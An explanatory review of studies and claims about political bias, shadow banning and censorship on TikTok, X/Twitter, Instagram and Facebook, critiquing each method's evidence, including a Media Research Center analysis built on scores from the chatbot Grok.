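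Eight academics tested the claims for Good Authority's *Was there censorship on TikTok after the U.S. takeover?* (2026). They tracked public videos that mentioned ICE, Pretti, Trump or Epstein, and compared them with videos about recipes and the Oscars. New posts on every subject fell almost to zero on January 25, the day of the outage. Posts about ICE and the shootings recovered about 24 hours later. Total views also collapsed and then began to rebound. If TikTok had been suppressing political videos, posts about recipes should not have fallen too.

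Other reports fit this explanation. Reason (2026) noted that several posts from the NFL, the American football league, reportedly showed zero views. The view counter was also unreliable. According to the Free Speech Center, TikTok said creators might temporarily see zero views on videos that people had watched.

The analysis is good evidence against sudden, broad suppression, but it could miss something narrower. A search for "Trump" finds posts by both supporters and critics, so the total could stay level if TikTok hid critical posts while supportive ones increased. The researchers also could not see private messages, where users said TikTok had blocked the word "Epstein". Michigan Public's *Researchers say no evidence of TikTok censorship, but they remain wary* (2026) reported that one of the researchers, Benjamin Guinaudeau, said subtle changes to the algorithm were nearly impossible to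 detect with the data TikTok provides.

### Half a million readings from 67 accounts

Ibrahim and Girmay's July 2026 study compared prominent TikTok accounts on opposing sides of three topics: immigration enforcement, Trump, and Israel and Palestine. They used Google searches to find accounts and chose 67, with between 2,500 and 22 million followers. They tried to cover the same range of sizes on each side. From April 3 to 28, 2026, their software read the public counters on these accounts' recent posts every hour, producing 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos.

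Three language models picked out the videos that were about one of the topics. The researchers took each video's side from its account, so a model that misunderstood a video's viewpoint could not move it to the other side. They measured reach as:

views per 1,000 followers = 1,000 × views ÷ followers

They took the highest figure recorded for each video and the median video for each account, then compared the accounts using a measure called Cliff's delta:

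delta = share of pairs in which side A's account scores higher − share in which side B's does

Each pair has one account from side A (pro-Trump or pro-Israel) and one from the other side. If there are no ties, a delta of 0.5 means side A's account wins three-quarters of the pairs.

| Unit of analysis | Trump: delta | Trump: p-value | Israel/Palestine: delta | Israel/Palestine: p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
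| Account | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Video | 0.40 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.24 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Hourly reading | Small | Too small for the software to represent | No more than 0.24 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷ |

Pooling the hourly readings makes it look nearly certain that TikTok was holding back critics of Trump and supporters of Palestine, but the pooled result is not reliable evidence of this. Readings of the same video are nearly identical (a correlation of 0.98), and in the shuffled-label check, the pooled test found a significant gap 95% of the time even though politics made no difference.

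The choice of unit changed the size of the gap as well as the p-values. For Trump, the gap was 0.08 between accounts and 0.40 between videos, although Ibrahim and Girmay write that its size stays essentially unchanged. Half of the accounts had five or fewer videos on a topic, while one had 164. A likely reason for the difference is that comparing videos gives more weight to accounts with many videos. A few such accounts with unusually high or low reach could explain much of the gap.

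The two sides also differed in ways that had nothing to do with their views:

- **Account size.** The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one. On this topic, larger accounts got hardly any more views than smaller ones. An account with 3.6 times the followers and the same number of views scores only 28% as high on views per follower.
- **Video age.** Pro-Israel videos were typically 128 hours old when the software first recorded them, and pro-Palestinian ones less than an hour old, so many of the latter had not yet collected most of their views.
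- **Language.** Pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic, and pro-Israel accounts almost never did. Among English videos alone, the gap leaned towards the pro-Palestinian side (−0.21) but was not significant.

### How much suppression could the study have missed?

The account-level result convincingly corrects the pooled one, but it doesn't show that TikTok treated the sides equally. The confidence interval for Israel and Palestine ran from −0.41 to 0.51, slightly wider than the one for Trump, which reached 0.49. If the true gap had been 0.5, the test would have detected it only 63% to 70% of the time. The immigration sample, 21 videos from 11 accounts, was too small to support any conclusion.

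A second analysis leaves even more room for doubt. The researchers compared individual videos, adjusting for followers, video age and similarities between videos from the same account. Their estimate, converted from logarithms, is that pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many views as anti-Trump ones, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 6 times. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results could easily have looked like this if TikTok had halved the reach of anti-Trump posts.

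The clearest difference was in how viewers reacted. Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts got more likes, shares and especially saves per view, though not noticeably more comments. Ibrahim and Girmay think this fits audience enthusiasm better than suppression. TikTok may instead have shown these videos mainly to people who already agreed with them, which would raise reactions per view while limiting reach. The researchers acknowledge that high engagement does not rule out suppression, and that they would need TikTok's logs to separate the platform's decisions from the audience's behaviour.

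### Comparing hashtags on TikTok and Instagram

TikTok has also faced accusations of serving the Chinese government, because its parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. For Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), analysts counted posts under hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. Instagram had more users, so they expected 1.5 to 2 Instagram posts for every TikTok post. Hashtags about pop culture and US politics came fairly close to this, but others did not:

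| Hashtags | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Tibet | 37.7 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Support for Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Support for Palestine | about 1.3 |

Hashtags supporting independence for Kashmir showed the opposite pattern, with over 600 times as many posts on TikTok. The institute saw a "strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to China's interests.

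The argument has some strengths. TikTok had used the same kind of comparison a month earlier to defend itself against claims of anti-Israel bias. The gaps were large and mostly in the direction that would serve China's interests. The *Guardian* had reported in 2019 that TikTok told moderators to censor videos mentioning the Tiananmen Square protests.

However, the analysts counted every post since each platform began. Paul Matzko of the Cato Institute objected that this includes years of Instagram posts from before TikTok existed, since Instagram launched in 2010 and TikTok's international version in 2017. For example, suppose Instagram users posted about a cause 100,000 times a year from 2011 to 2017, then lost interest and posted 10,000 times a year from 2018 to 2023, while TikTok users posted 5,000 times a year from 2018 to 2023. Instagram's yearly count would be twice TikTok's from 2018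 on, but its lifetime total would be about 25 times as large (760,000 posts versus 30,000).

Matzko's evidence for such a decline is mixed. He points to peaks in US searches for Tibet in 2008 and 2016 and says Instagram already had hundreds of millions of users at the time, which cannot be true of 2008 because Instagram launched in 2010. His other main objection is that TikTok's users are younger and may care about different causes.

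A more basic problem is that the totals measure how many posts people made, not how many people saw them. Demotion reduces views but doesn't change the post count unless discouraged users stop posting. Removals would lower the count, but so would a lack of interest. A better comparison would count both views and posts over the same months, and include causes unrelated to China that faded at the same time as the Tibet campaign.

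Researchers from Rutgers University and the institute later produced stronger evidence in *Information manipulation on TikTok and its relation to American users' beliefs* (Finkelstein, Yanovsky and colleagues, 2025). Posing as American 16-year-olds, they opened 24 new accounts on each of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. They used each account to search for either "Uyghur", "Xinjiang", "Tibet" or "Tiananmen". TikTok returned much less content critical of China than the other two platforms did. It also showed a high ratio of pro-China to anti-China videos, even though users liked and commented on the critical videos more, so popularity does not easily explain the result.

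Unlike the hashtag totals, this test examines what a platform shows, but its results still depend on what people upload. If TikTok has few critical videos about Tibet, a fair search engine will return few, and those may be unusually popular. Finkelstein and colleagues also warn that the Chinese government can use fake accounts and paid influencers to flood any platform with flattering or irrelevant videos. TikTok might then return more propaganda without having changed its algorithm to favour China.

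### Reports of suppressed pro-Palestinian posts

In 2023 Human Rights Watch accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of systematically censoring content about Palestine. It compiled takedowns that users had reported. The best argument for this method is that each case can be checked individually. If Instagram deletes a post that its rules allow, that is a mistake whether or not it makes the same mistake with pro-Israel posts. A large collection can also reveal a recurring cause, such as a filter that misclassifies an Arabic phrase.

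A collection of complaints can't show the rate of wrongful removals, because it leaves out the posts that stayed up. It also can't show that one side fares worse, since an organisation that asks for pro-Palestinian cases will mostly receive those. To compare the sides, researchers would need to draw posts at random from each, follow them from publication, and have people who don't know the outcome judge which removals were mistakes.

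Totals can also mislead in the opposite direction. Ibrahim and Girmay discuss a 2025 analysis by Radway and Edelson in which pro-Palestinian TikTok videos had nearly five times as many views on average as pro-Israel ones, but a lower median. This can happen when a few videos go viral. If one side's five videos get 100, 100, 100, 100 and 9,600 views, and the other side's get 400 each, the first side has five times the average and a quarter of the median. Someone could therefore cite the average as proof that TikTok favours Palestinians, or the median as proof that it suppresses them.

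A peer-reviewed study of the May 2021 fighting had a similar weakness. According to Ibrahim and Girmay, it treated 318 TikTok videos as independent even though one side's accounts had around ten times as many followers on average.

### Asking Grok whether X favours Democrats

The Media Research Center, a conservative group, claims that X favours Democrats. Its method appears in NewsBusters' *Exposed X Algorithm Propping Up Harris Amid Trump VP Announcement* (2024). In June 2024, the Center's researchers asked Grok to score politicians from 1 to 100 on "mass appeal", "reputation", "toxicity" and "follow" (how well they keep followers). They then asked Grok eight times how much each score counted and averaged the answers. The published figures imply this formula:

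visibility = 0.38 × mass appeal + 0.30 × reputation + 0.21 × (100 − toxicity) + 0.11 × follow

Kamala Harris's scores of 85, 72, 25 and 90 give about 79.5, which matches the published result. JD Vance scored 58.1. The Center concluded that X was boosting Harris and limiting Vance's reach.

The arithmetic is correct, but both the scores and the weights came from answers by the chatbot Grok. The Center gives no evidence that Grok could look up real scores in X's ranking system. A language model will usually produce a plausible number when asked for one, and eight similar answers show that it is consistent but not that it is accurate. The Washington Examiner's *X boosts radicals on the Left and considers Schumer ‘King of Congress’* treated such scores as ratings from X's algorithm, including one that made Maxine Waters the least toxic member of the House. The scores may only reflect what Grok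 learned about these people from its training data.

The Center has a reasonable case for examining Grok's opinions, because Grok plays a role in X's post labels and newer ranking model. If Grok rates Democrats more favourably, that could eventually affect what people see. The 2024 study did not test for this effect by checking whether accounts with high Grok scores get more views than similar accounts with low scores.

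The *Washington Post* studied the 100 congressional accounts that tweeted most, half from each party. Nearly all the tweets that went "mega-viral" came from Republicans, whose tweets collected billions more views in total than Democrats' did, according to the article, which Reader Supported News reposted as *On Elon Musk's X, Republicans Go Viral as Democrats Disappear*. A preprint by Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic suggested a possible bias in engagement towards Elon Musk and some Republican-leaning accounts, according to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*.

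These counts are better evidence than Grok's scores because they record something that happened on X. But they don't prove that the algorithm favours Republicans, since many users left X after Musk bought it, and those who stayed may prefer Republican posts. The sock-puppet audits, which found some tilt to the right, are more informative. The Center has nevertheless repeated its claim for members of Congress (Schneider 2025, *Can’t Blame Jack Dorsey This Time*) and extended it to news outlets (Media Research Center 2025).

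### Testing Twitter accounts for shadow bans

Before Musk bought Twitter, researchers could test directly for some kinds of shadow ban. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, checked more than 2.5 million profiles in April 2020 for three restrictions:

- **Suggestion ban:** Twitter never suggests the account when people search or mention someone.
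- **Search ban:** the account doesn't appear in search results, even for its exact name.
- **Ghost ban:** a notice that the tweet is unavailable replaces the user's tweets.

The study started from four groups of accounts and traced the networks around them through replies and retweets. On average, Twitter had restricted 2.3% of the accounts in the networks around randomly chosen users, 2.0% around suspected bots, 0.7% around celebrities and 0.5% around members of the French parliament. Of the three types of restriction, suggestion bans were by far the most common and ghost bans the rarest.

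Twitter had said in 2018 that such problems were bugs. Le Merrer and colleagues argued that a random bug would have affected accounts evenly, but restricted accounts tended to cluster. In the networks around random users, about 17% of a restricted account's contacts were also restricted, compared with 2% of other accounts' contacts. That makes a purely random bug unlikely, but a bug that affected certain kinds of account or a rule against spam networks could also produce clusters.

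This kind of test has an advantage over view counts because an account missing from a search for its exact name really is less visible. But it can't detect posts that Twitter ranked lower in people's feeds, so it probably undercounts demotion. The four groups also didn't separate left from right.

Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023) tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts for shadow bans several times in 2020 and 2021 for *Silenced on social media*. Shadow bans were fairly rare, and accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to receive them. An earlier summary of the project, *An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021), reported little sign that right-wing accounts were more likely to be shadow-banned, after controlling for incivility, bot-like behaviour and network size.

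These results describe Twitter under its previous owners. They also depend on the control variables. If the incivility measure was more likely to count right-wing insults than left-wing ones, adjusting for it could hide a real difference in treatment.

### When one side breaks the rules more often

*Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (2024), by Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended far more of the pro-Trump users than the pro-Biden ones, but the pro-Trump users had also shared many more links to low-quality news sites. A platform that applied the same rule to everyone who shared such links would therefore have suspended more of Trump's supporters.

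The fact-checkers and journalists who judge which sites are low-quality may lean left. Mosleh and colleagues tried to address this by using ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and from Republicans alone. The difference in sharing remained, which makes it hard to attribute the result entirely to left-leaning raters.

It does not show that Twitter's actual rules were fair. The researchers could not see why Twitter had suspended each account, and a company can also slant its enforcement by choosing which offences to punish. If it suspends people for misleading health claims but ignores threats, the side that makes more threats benefits. A slanted list can have the same effect. In this invented example, each side has 1,000 accounts, and the platform suspends one in five of those that often link to sites on its list:

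| | Right-leaning accounts | Left-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Often share unreliable links | 300 | 200 |
| Often link to sites on the platform's list | 300 | 100 |
| Suspended | 60 | 20 |

Different behaviour explains part of the gap in suspensions, and the platform's incomplete list of sites explains the rest. With a complete list, the platform would have suspended 60 accounts on the right and 40 on the left. A critic who looks only at the totals will say the platform is three times as harsh on the right, and the company can reply that it suspended exactly 20% of the offenders on each side. Separating the two causes requires an independent judgement of the sites that the platform left off its list.

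### Records of removed posts

Outsiders can also compile their own removal records by checking which posts disappear. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, did this for the Facebook pages of 2,551 US news publishers around the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. They found 10,811 missing posts but could not tell whether Facebook or the publishers had removed them. Their daily checks could also miss posts that disappeared within a day.

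Even a perfect count of removals is a poor measure of their effect. Facebook posts got 90% of their engagement within 30 hours, and in normal times the typical missing post stayed up for 21 hours. Goldstein and colleagues estimate that the removals prevented only 21% of the posts' expected engagement. For 1,416 older posts that disappeared from January 12 onwards, the estimate was below 1%. If a platform removes 100 posts from each party, but takes down one party's within an hour and the other's after two days, the first party's posts lose more of their audience even though the counts are equal.

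Since September 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required large platforms to send a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision in the EU to a public database. Each statement gives the type of restriction, the type of content, the law or platform rule behind the decision, when the platform acted and whether it used automation.

*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed all 353 million records that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. It compared the records with each other and with the platforms' separate transparency reports, and found many inconsistencies, most of them from X. Some of the problems arose because the database's categories did not always fit what platforms needed to report. The study covers only 2023, so data quality may have changed since.

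The volume of records also reflects how platforms moderate and report. Trujillo and colleagues note that TikTok supplied more than 60% of the data in another team's study of the first 60 days. A total for "social media in Europe" would therefore mostly describe TikTok. A rise in one platform's records could mean that it removed more posts, that its users broke more rules, or that it began filing separate statements for decisions it used to leave out.

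Even accurate records would not reveal viewpoint bias. The database doesn't include the removed posts or identify their authors, so researchers can't sort the decisions by political side. It also leaves out posts that the platform allowed. If a researcher learned that 6,000 of 10,000 removals for hate speech came from the right, they would still need to know how many posts each side had written and how many of them broke the rules to judge whether the removals were biased. The statements cover restrictions on content that is illegal or breaks a platform's terms, so a post that ranks low only because the model predicts little engagement leaves no record.

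The database is more useful for choosing what to investigate. For example, a sudden increase in automated removals before an election would be a good reason to run a paired test on that platform. Users also receive a statement when a platform restricts their posts. Volunteers from both political sides could give researchers these statements along with their posts, including those the platform left up. This would supply much of the information missing from the public records.

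## Experiments and recordings with real users

Volunteers can also record what a platform shows them. Unlike sock puppets, they have real histories and habits, and researchers can test whether a slanted feed changes their opinions.

### Extensions, donated data and paid switching

Most of these studies rely on a browser extension that volunteers install to copy the posts on each page they view. In data donation, volunteers give researchers their platform records or recordings of their feeds. To measure effects on opinion, researchers can pay people to change a setting, such as switching from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one, and survey them before and after.

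For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, researchers collected the 806 users' Twitter feeds that Efstratiou and colleagues later reanalysed, and asked those users what they thought of the tweets. The users only slightly preferred the tweets in the algorithmic feed, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

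Because more than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, Efstratiou and colleagues matched 188 right-leaning people with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Elon Musk's account appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. *The New York Times*, the Associated Press, CNN and *The Washington Post* were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none were in the top ten in the algorithmic feeds.

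Groups of volunteers are often too small to divide by politics. In *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (2023), Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi used data from 51 far-left participants to estimate that Twitter amplified tweets from these users' far-left friends by 22%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 43%. For right-leaning friends the estimate was −11%, but the interval ran from −33% to +12%, so Twitter could have been demoting or promoting those tweets.

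Volunteers are also unusual, since many people won't install a stranger's software. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited X users through two survey companies. At one of them, 4,293 people started the screening task but only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others were using phones or unsupported browsers. A desktop extension records nothing from the phone app. Participants can be asked to use only the website for a while, but that changes the habits the researchers want to study.

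Consent is complicated because a volunteer's recorded feed includes posts by friends who have not agreed to share them. Researchers may therefore withhold the posts when they publish their data, which prevents others from checking the political labels. Platforms have also taken legal action over browser extensions.

### Seven weeks on a different feed

In 2023 X let every user choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so researchers could experiment with the two feeds without the company's help. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this with members of the polling company YouGov's US panel, assigning each participant to one of the two feeds. YouGov contacted 13,265 people in July 2023 and excluded those who used X less than several times a month. Of the rest, 6,043 agreed to take part and completed the first survey, and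 4,965 also completed the second, about seven weeks later. Participants earned $0.50 for the first survey and $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and completing the second.

YouGov's software assigned each person at random to one of the two feeds, whichever they had used before. The study therefore contained two experiments:

| Feed before the study | Participants | What the researchers compared |
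|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 1,206 | Staying on it, or switching the algorithm on |
| Algorithmic (X's default) | 3,759 | Staying on it, or switching the algorithm off |

About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The researchers grouped everyone by assigned feed, including those who strayed. This may slightly understate the effect of using a feed, but it keeps the groups comparable, since people who strayed may differ from those who didn't.

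For extra pay, 784 people ran an extension after the first survey and 599 after the second. The extension saved the first 100 posts in each feed to a file, which participants uploaded. The language model Llama 3 labelled the posts, and the researchers checked samples of these labels against human labels.

| Type of post | Share of chronological feed | Share of algorithmic feed | Estimated relative change |
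|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |

The last column comes from a model that compares each user's two feeds, so its values differ slightly from those calculated from the raw shares. Posts in the algorithmic feed also averaged more likes, at 13,212 compared with 2,781 in the other feed.

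The algorithm amplified conservative posts relative to the chronological feed, but liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds. That is unsurprising in a sample with 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans. In the algorithmic feed, liberal and conservative news outlets both lost more than half of their share, perhaps partly because the chronological baseline favours accounts that post often.

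Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right. Of the people who switched, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched also gave higher priority to issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, and were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the middle to about the 55th percentile. Party affiliation and feelings towards the two parties did not change.

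Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The estimate was 0.02 standard deviations, and the published p-value of 0.45 implies a 95% interval from about −0.03 to +0.06. The interval therefore excludes a leftward shift as large as the rightward one.

### Why switching off might not reverse the effect

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed. An algorithmic feed shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and users then follow some of those accounts. When users return to the chronological feed, they still see posts from the accounts they added.

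To test this, the researchers looked up whom 2,387 participants followed, with their permission. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. At the end of the study, posts by conservative accounts were nine percentage points (60%) more common in the chronological feeds of participants who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm than in the chronological feeds of those who had not. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

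This is a plausible mechanism, and the recordings support the claim that users keep following accounts they found through the algorithm after they leave the algorithmic feed. The evidence for a link to opinions is weaker. The researchers measured both opinions and follows at the end, so someone whose views had already moved right might then have followed a conservative activist. The sample was also small. Only 556 of the people who shared their account names had started on the chronological feed. Of these, 11.7% of those who switched followed a conservative account, against 8.0% of those who stayed, a difference of about ten people.

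The two starting groups may also have differed in ways that affected the results. People on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news. Reweighting the groups to match on these traits did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that reweighting can't correct for personality, such as a desire for control. Because the algorithmic feed is the default, many people in the chronological group had probably used it before, so the study may not have captured their first exposure to it.

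Republicans and independents seem to account for the shift in opinion, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. The algorithm changed their feeds less than it changed Democrats' feeds, raising the conservative share of political posts from 52.4% to 54.2%, compared with 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that conservative messages are more persuasive to people already receptive to them.

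The authors also warn that the results apply to active users of one platform in one period, about a year before Musk endorsed Trump, and may depend on the owner's preferences. X could have changed its algorithm during the study without their knowledge. They preregistered the experiment but chose the sample size based on their budget, without a power calculation.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain (*Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions*, 2026) that the algorithm promotes engaging posts, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. The experiment can't confirm or refute that view because it compares whole feeds, which shows how the algorithm affected users but not why conservative posts did well.

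### Stated values and replies

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied which posts the For You feed favoured from accounts that users already followed. They excluded the posts that X adds from strangers so that they could study selection separately. (The lead author is Ziv Epstein, not the Robert Epstein who studies Google.) In September and October 2024, 715 US users installed an extension that recorded both of their feeds. The researchers used quotas for ethnicity, gender and party to make the sample resemble the country.

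A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and participants said how much each value mattered to them. The algorithm amplified posts that expressed tradition, the security of society and respect for rules, and demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature.

For each participant, the researchers then compared two rankings of the 19 values, one by importance to that person and the other by how strongly the algorithm amplified them. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0 means they are unrelated. They made the same comparison for the posts that users liked, reposted and replied to:

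| Values compared with users' own | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Amplified by the algorithm | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Amplified, in a repeat study | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| In posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| In posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| In posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The accounts people followed generally matched their values, with a correlation of 0.30 for both parties. The algorithm's choices did not, and Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are part of the reason. Democrats may reply to posts they object to, and X may then show them more such posts because it has given replies far more weight than likes.

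The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had 961 labelled reactions from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8% of reactions, which suggests only about 65 replies. They say future studies must test the mechanism with an experiment.

The party gap may also have a simpler explanation. The article appears to compare every participant with the same overall list of amplified values. If so, Democrats could score lower because they care less about tradition and conformity, even if X applied the same ranking to everyone. The outcome would still be unequal, but it would not show that X had learned to provoke Democrats.

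Press coverage went beyond the study's findings. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026), 404 Media reported that X serves more "ragebait" to Democrats. The researchers had measured values, not anger, and a post about respecting rules does not necessarily provoke anger. Epstein told Gault that the study was observational and that the cause of the party gap was unknown. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) said that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but likes and reposts, which are much more common than replies, went mostly to posts that matched users' values. Milli and colleagues provide more direct evidence on anger, having found that Twitter's algorithm favoured angry and hostile political tweets.

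### Reordering the feed from outside

Researchers have to change how many hostile posts people see to find out how those posts affect them. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X in the summer of 2024, using an extension that reordered the feed before the user saw it. When a participant opened the For You page, the extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then returned the reordered feed, which took about three seconds on first opening.

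The study lasted ten days, and feeds were left unchanged for the first three as a baseline. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, and in the other it added hostile posts. The researchers had no access to X's full stock of posts, so they took the added ones from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed in their original order.

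| | Hostile posts pushed down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with controls | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party the day after the study (0 to 100) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Democrats and Republicans reacted similarly. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, which makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

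Piccardi and colleagues equate the change in warmth with about three years of growth in partisan hostility in the United States. The comparison gives a sense of scale, but it could suggest a more lasting change than they measured. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, and the effects on emotions had already faded by then. Both intervals also reach almost to zero.

They also suggest that platforms could demote hostile posts at little commercial cost, because engagement did not change significantly. The data don't justify much confidence in this. People who received extra hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they saw, compared with 0.52% in the control group. The study was too small to distinguish this difference from chance, but if real, it would be large enough to matter to a company.

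Participants also had to be Democrats or Republicans who used X in a desktop browser and whose feeds were at least 5% political. The study shows that outsiders can alter a real feed without the platform's permission. It doesn't show how much hostility X's algorithm adds, since the researchers' own ranking produced the change. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo told Science Media Centre Spain, in *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, that journalists and public authorities could use the method too. The researchers have published a practical guide, *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024).

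### Twitter's permanent control group

When Twitter introduced its ranking algorithm in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological feed, a control group that no outsider could have created. In Twitter's own experiment, Huszár and colleagues compared these users with a sample of everyone else from April to August 2020. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it had been on the screen for half a second.

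The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries. The right's advantage was largest in Canada, where the algorithm amplified the Conservatives by 167% and the Liberals by 43%, and in the United Kingdom, where it amplified the Conservatives by 176% and Labour by 112%. Germany was the only country without a significant difference between right and left.

But when the researchers calculated amplification separately for each politician, they found no significant link with party. The two results can both be true because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. In this invented example, each party has two politicians, and the algorithm doubles the reach of all four from 100 users to 200:

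| | Party's reach, chronological feed | Party's reach, algorithmic feed | Amplification of each politician | Amplification of the party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A: both politicians always reach the same users | 100 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Party B: the algorithm finds each politician different users | 100 | 400 | 100% | 300% |

Party reach is the better measure of how many voters see a party's message. The individual figures are more relevant to the claim that Twitter favoured politicians because of their party, and they don't support it. They don't prove equal treatment either, because amplification varied so much within parties, from below zero to about 400%, that a modest party difference would be hard to detect.

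The researchers also examined tweets linking to US news articles, and the result depended on which company's ratings they used to classify the outlets. Under AllSides's ratings, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and outlets on the right marginally more than those on the left. Under Ad Fontes's ratings, amplification was relatively low for outlets on the left and similar across most other categories. The two companies disagreed most about outlets on the left.

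The randomised experiment had flaws despite its size. Users in the control group saw tweets that others had found through the algorithm and shared, which probably made the two groups more alike and the measured effects too small. Twitter had also used differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the experiment influenced the algorithm it was measuring. The study recorded only what people saw, so it could not have found the shift in opinion that Gauthier and colleagues measured with a much smaller sample.

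### The Meta studies of the 2020 election

Meta let academics work with its staff on a series of studies of the 2020 US election, listed in Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In the study most similar to the X experiment, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved some consenting users to a chronological feed from late September to late December. These users spent much less time on the platforms. According to Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023), they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

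Related studies also found little change in opinion. Removing reshared posts reduced people's political knowledge but not their polarisation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reported that Facebook users saw a lot of content from their own side, but found no evidence that it made them more polarised.

The re-ranking experiment tested a different change from these studies, although Gayo Avello thought it appeared to contradict their findings. A chronological feed alters many things at once, while the extension on X removed nearly all the hostile posts and left the rest. The X feed-switching experiment also found no effect from turning an algorithm off, which is consistent with Meta's null result. Neither study shows what would happen if Facebook users with no experience of the algorithm switched it on.

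Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that these measures had changed the baseline algorithmic feed during the experiment and that Guess and colleagues had not reported them. Readers might conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from untrustworthy sources, when some of that protection came from the emergency changes.

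Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues calculated that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. As a rough calculation, the algorithmic feed had 59 untrustworthy posts for every 100 in the chronological feed. If the emergency measures had reduced the algorithmic feed's number by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them (59 ÷ 0.76), and the difference between the feeds would shrink from 41% to 22%. The measures covered only part of the experiment, so the correction would be smaller.

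However, the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues had no comparison group of users unaffected by the measures. Changes in the news could have caused some of the drop. A surge of false claims after the election could also have made the drop smaller.

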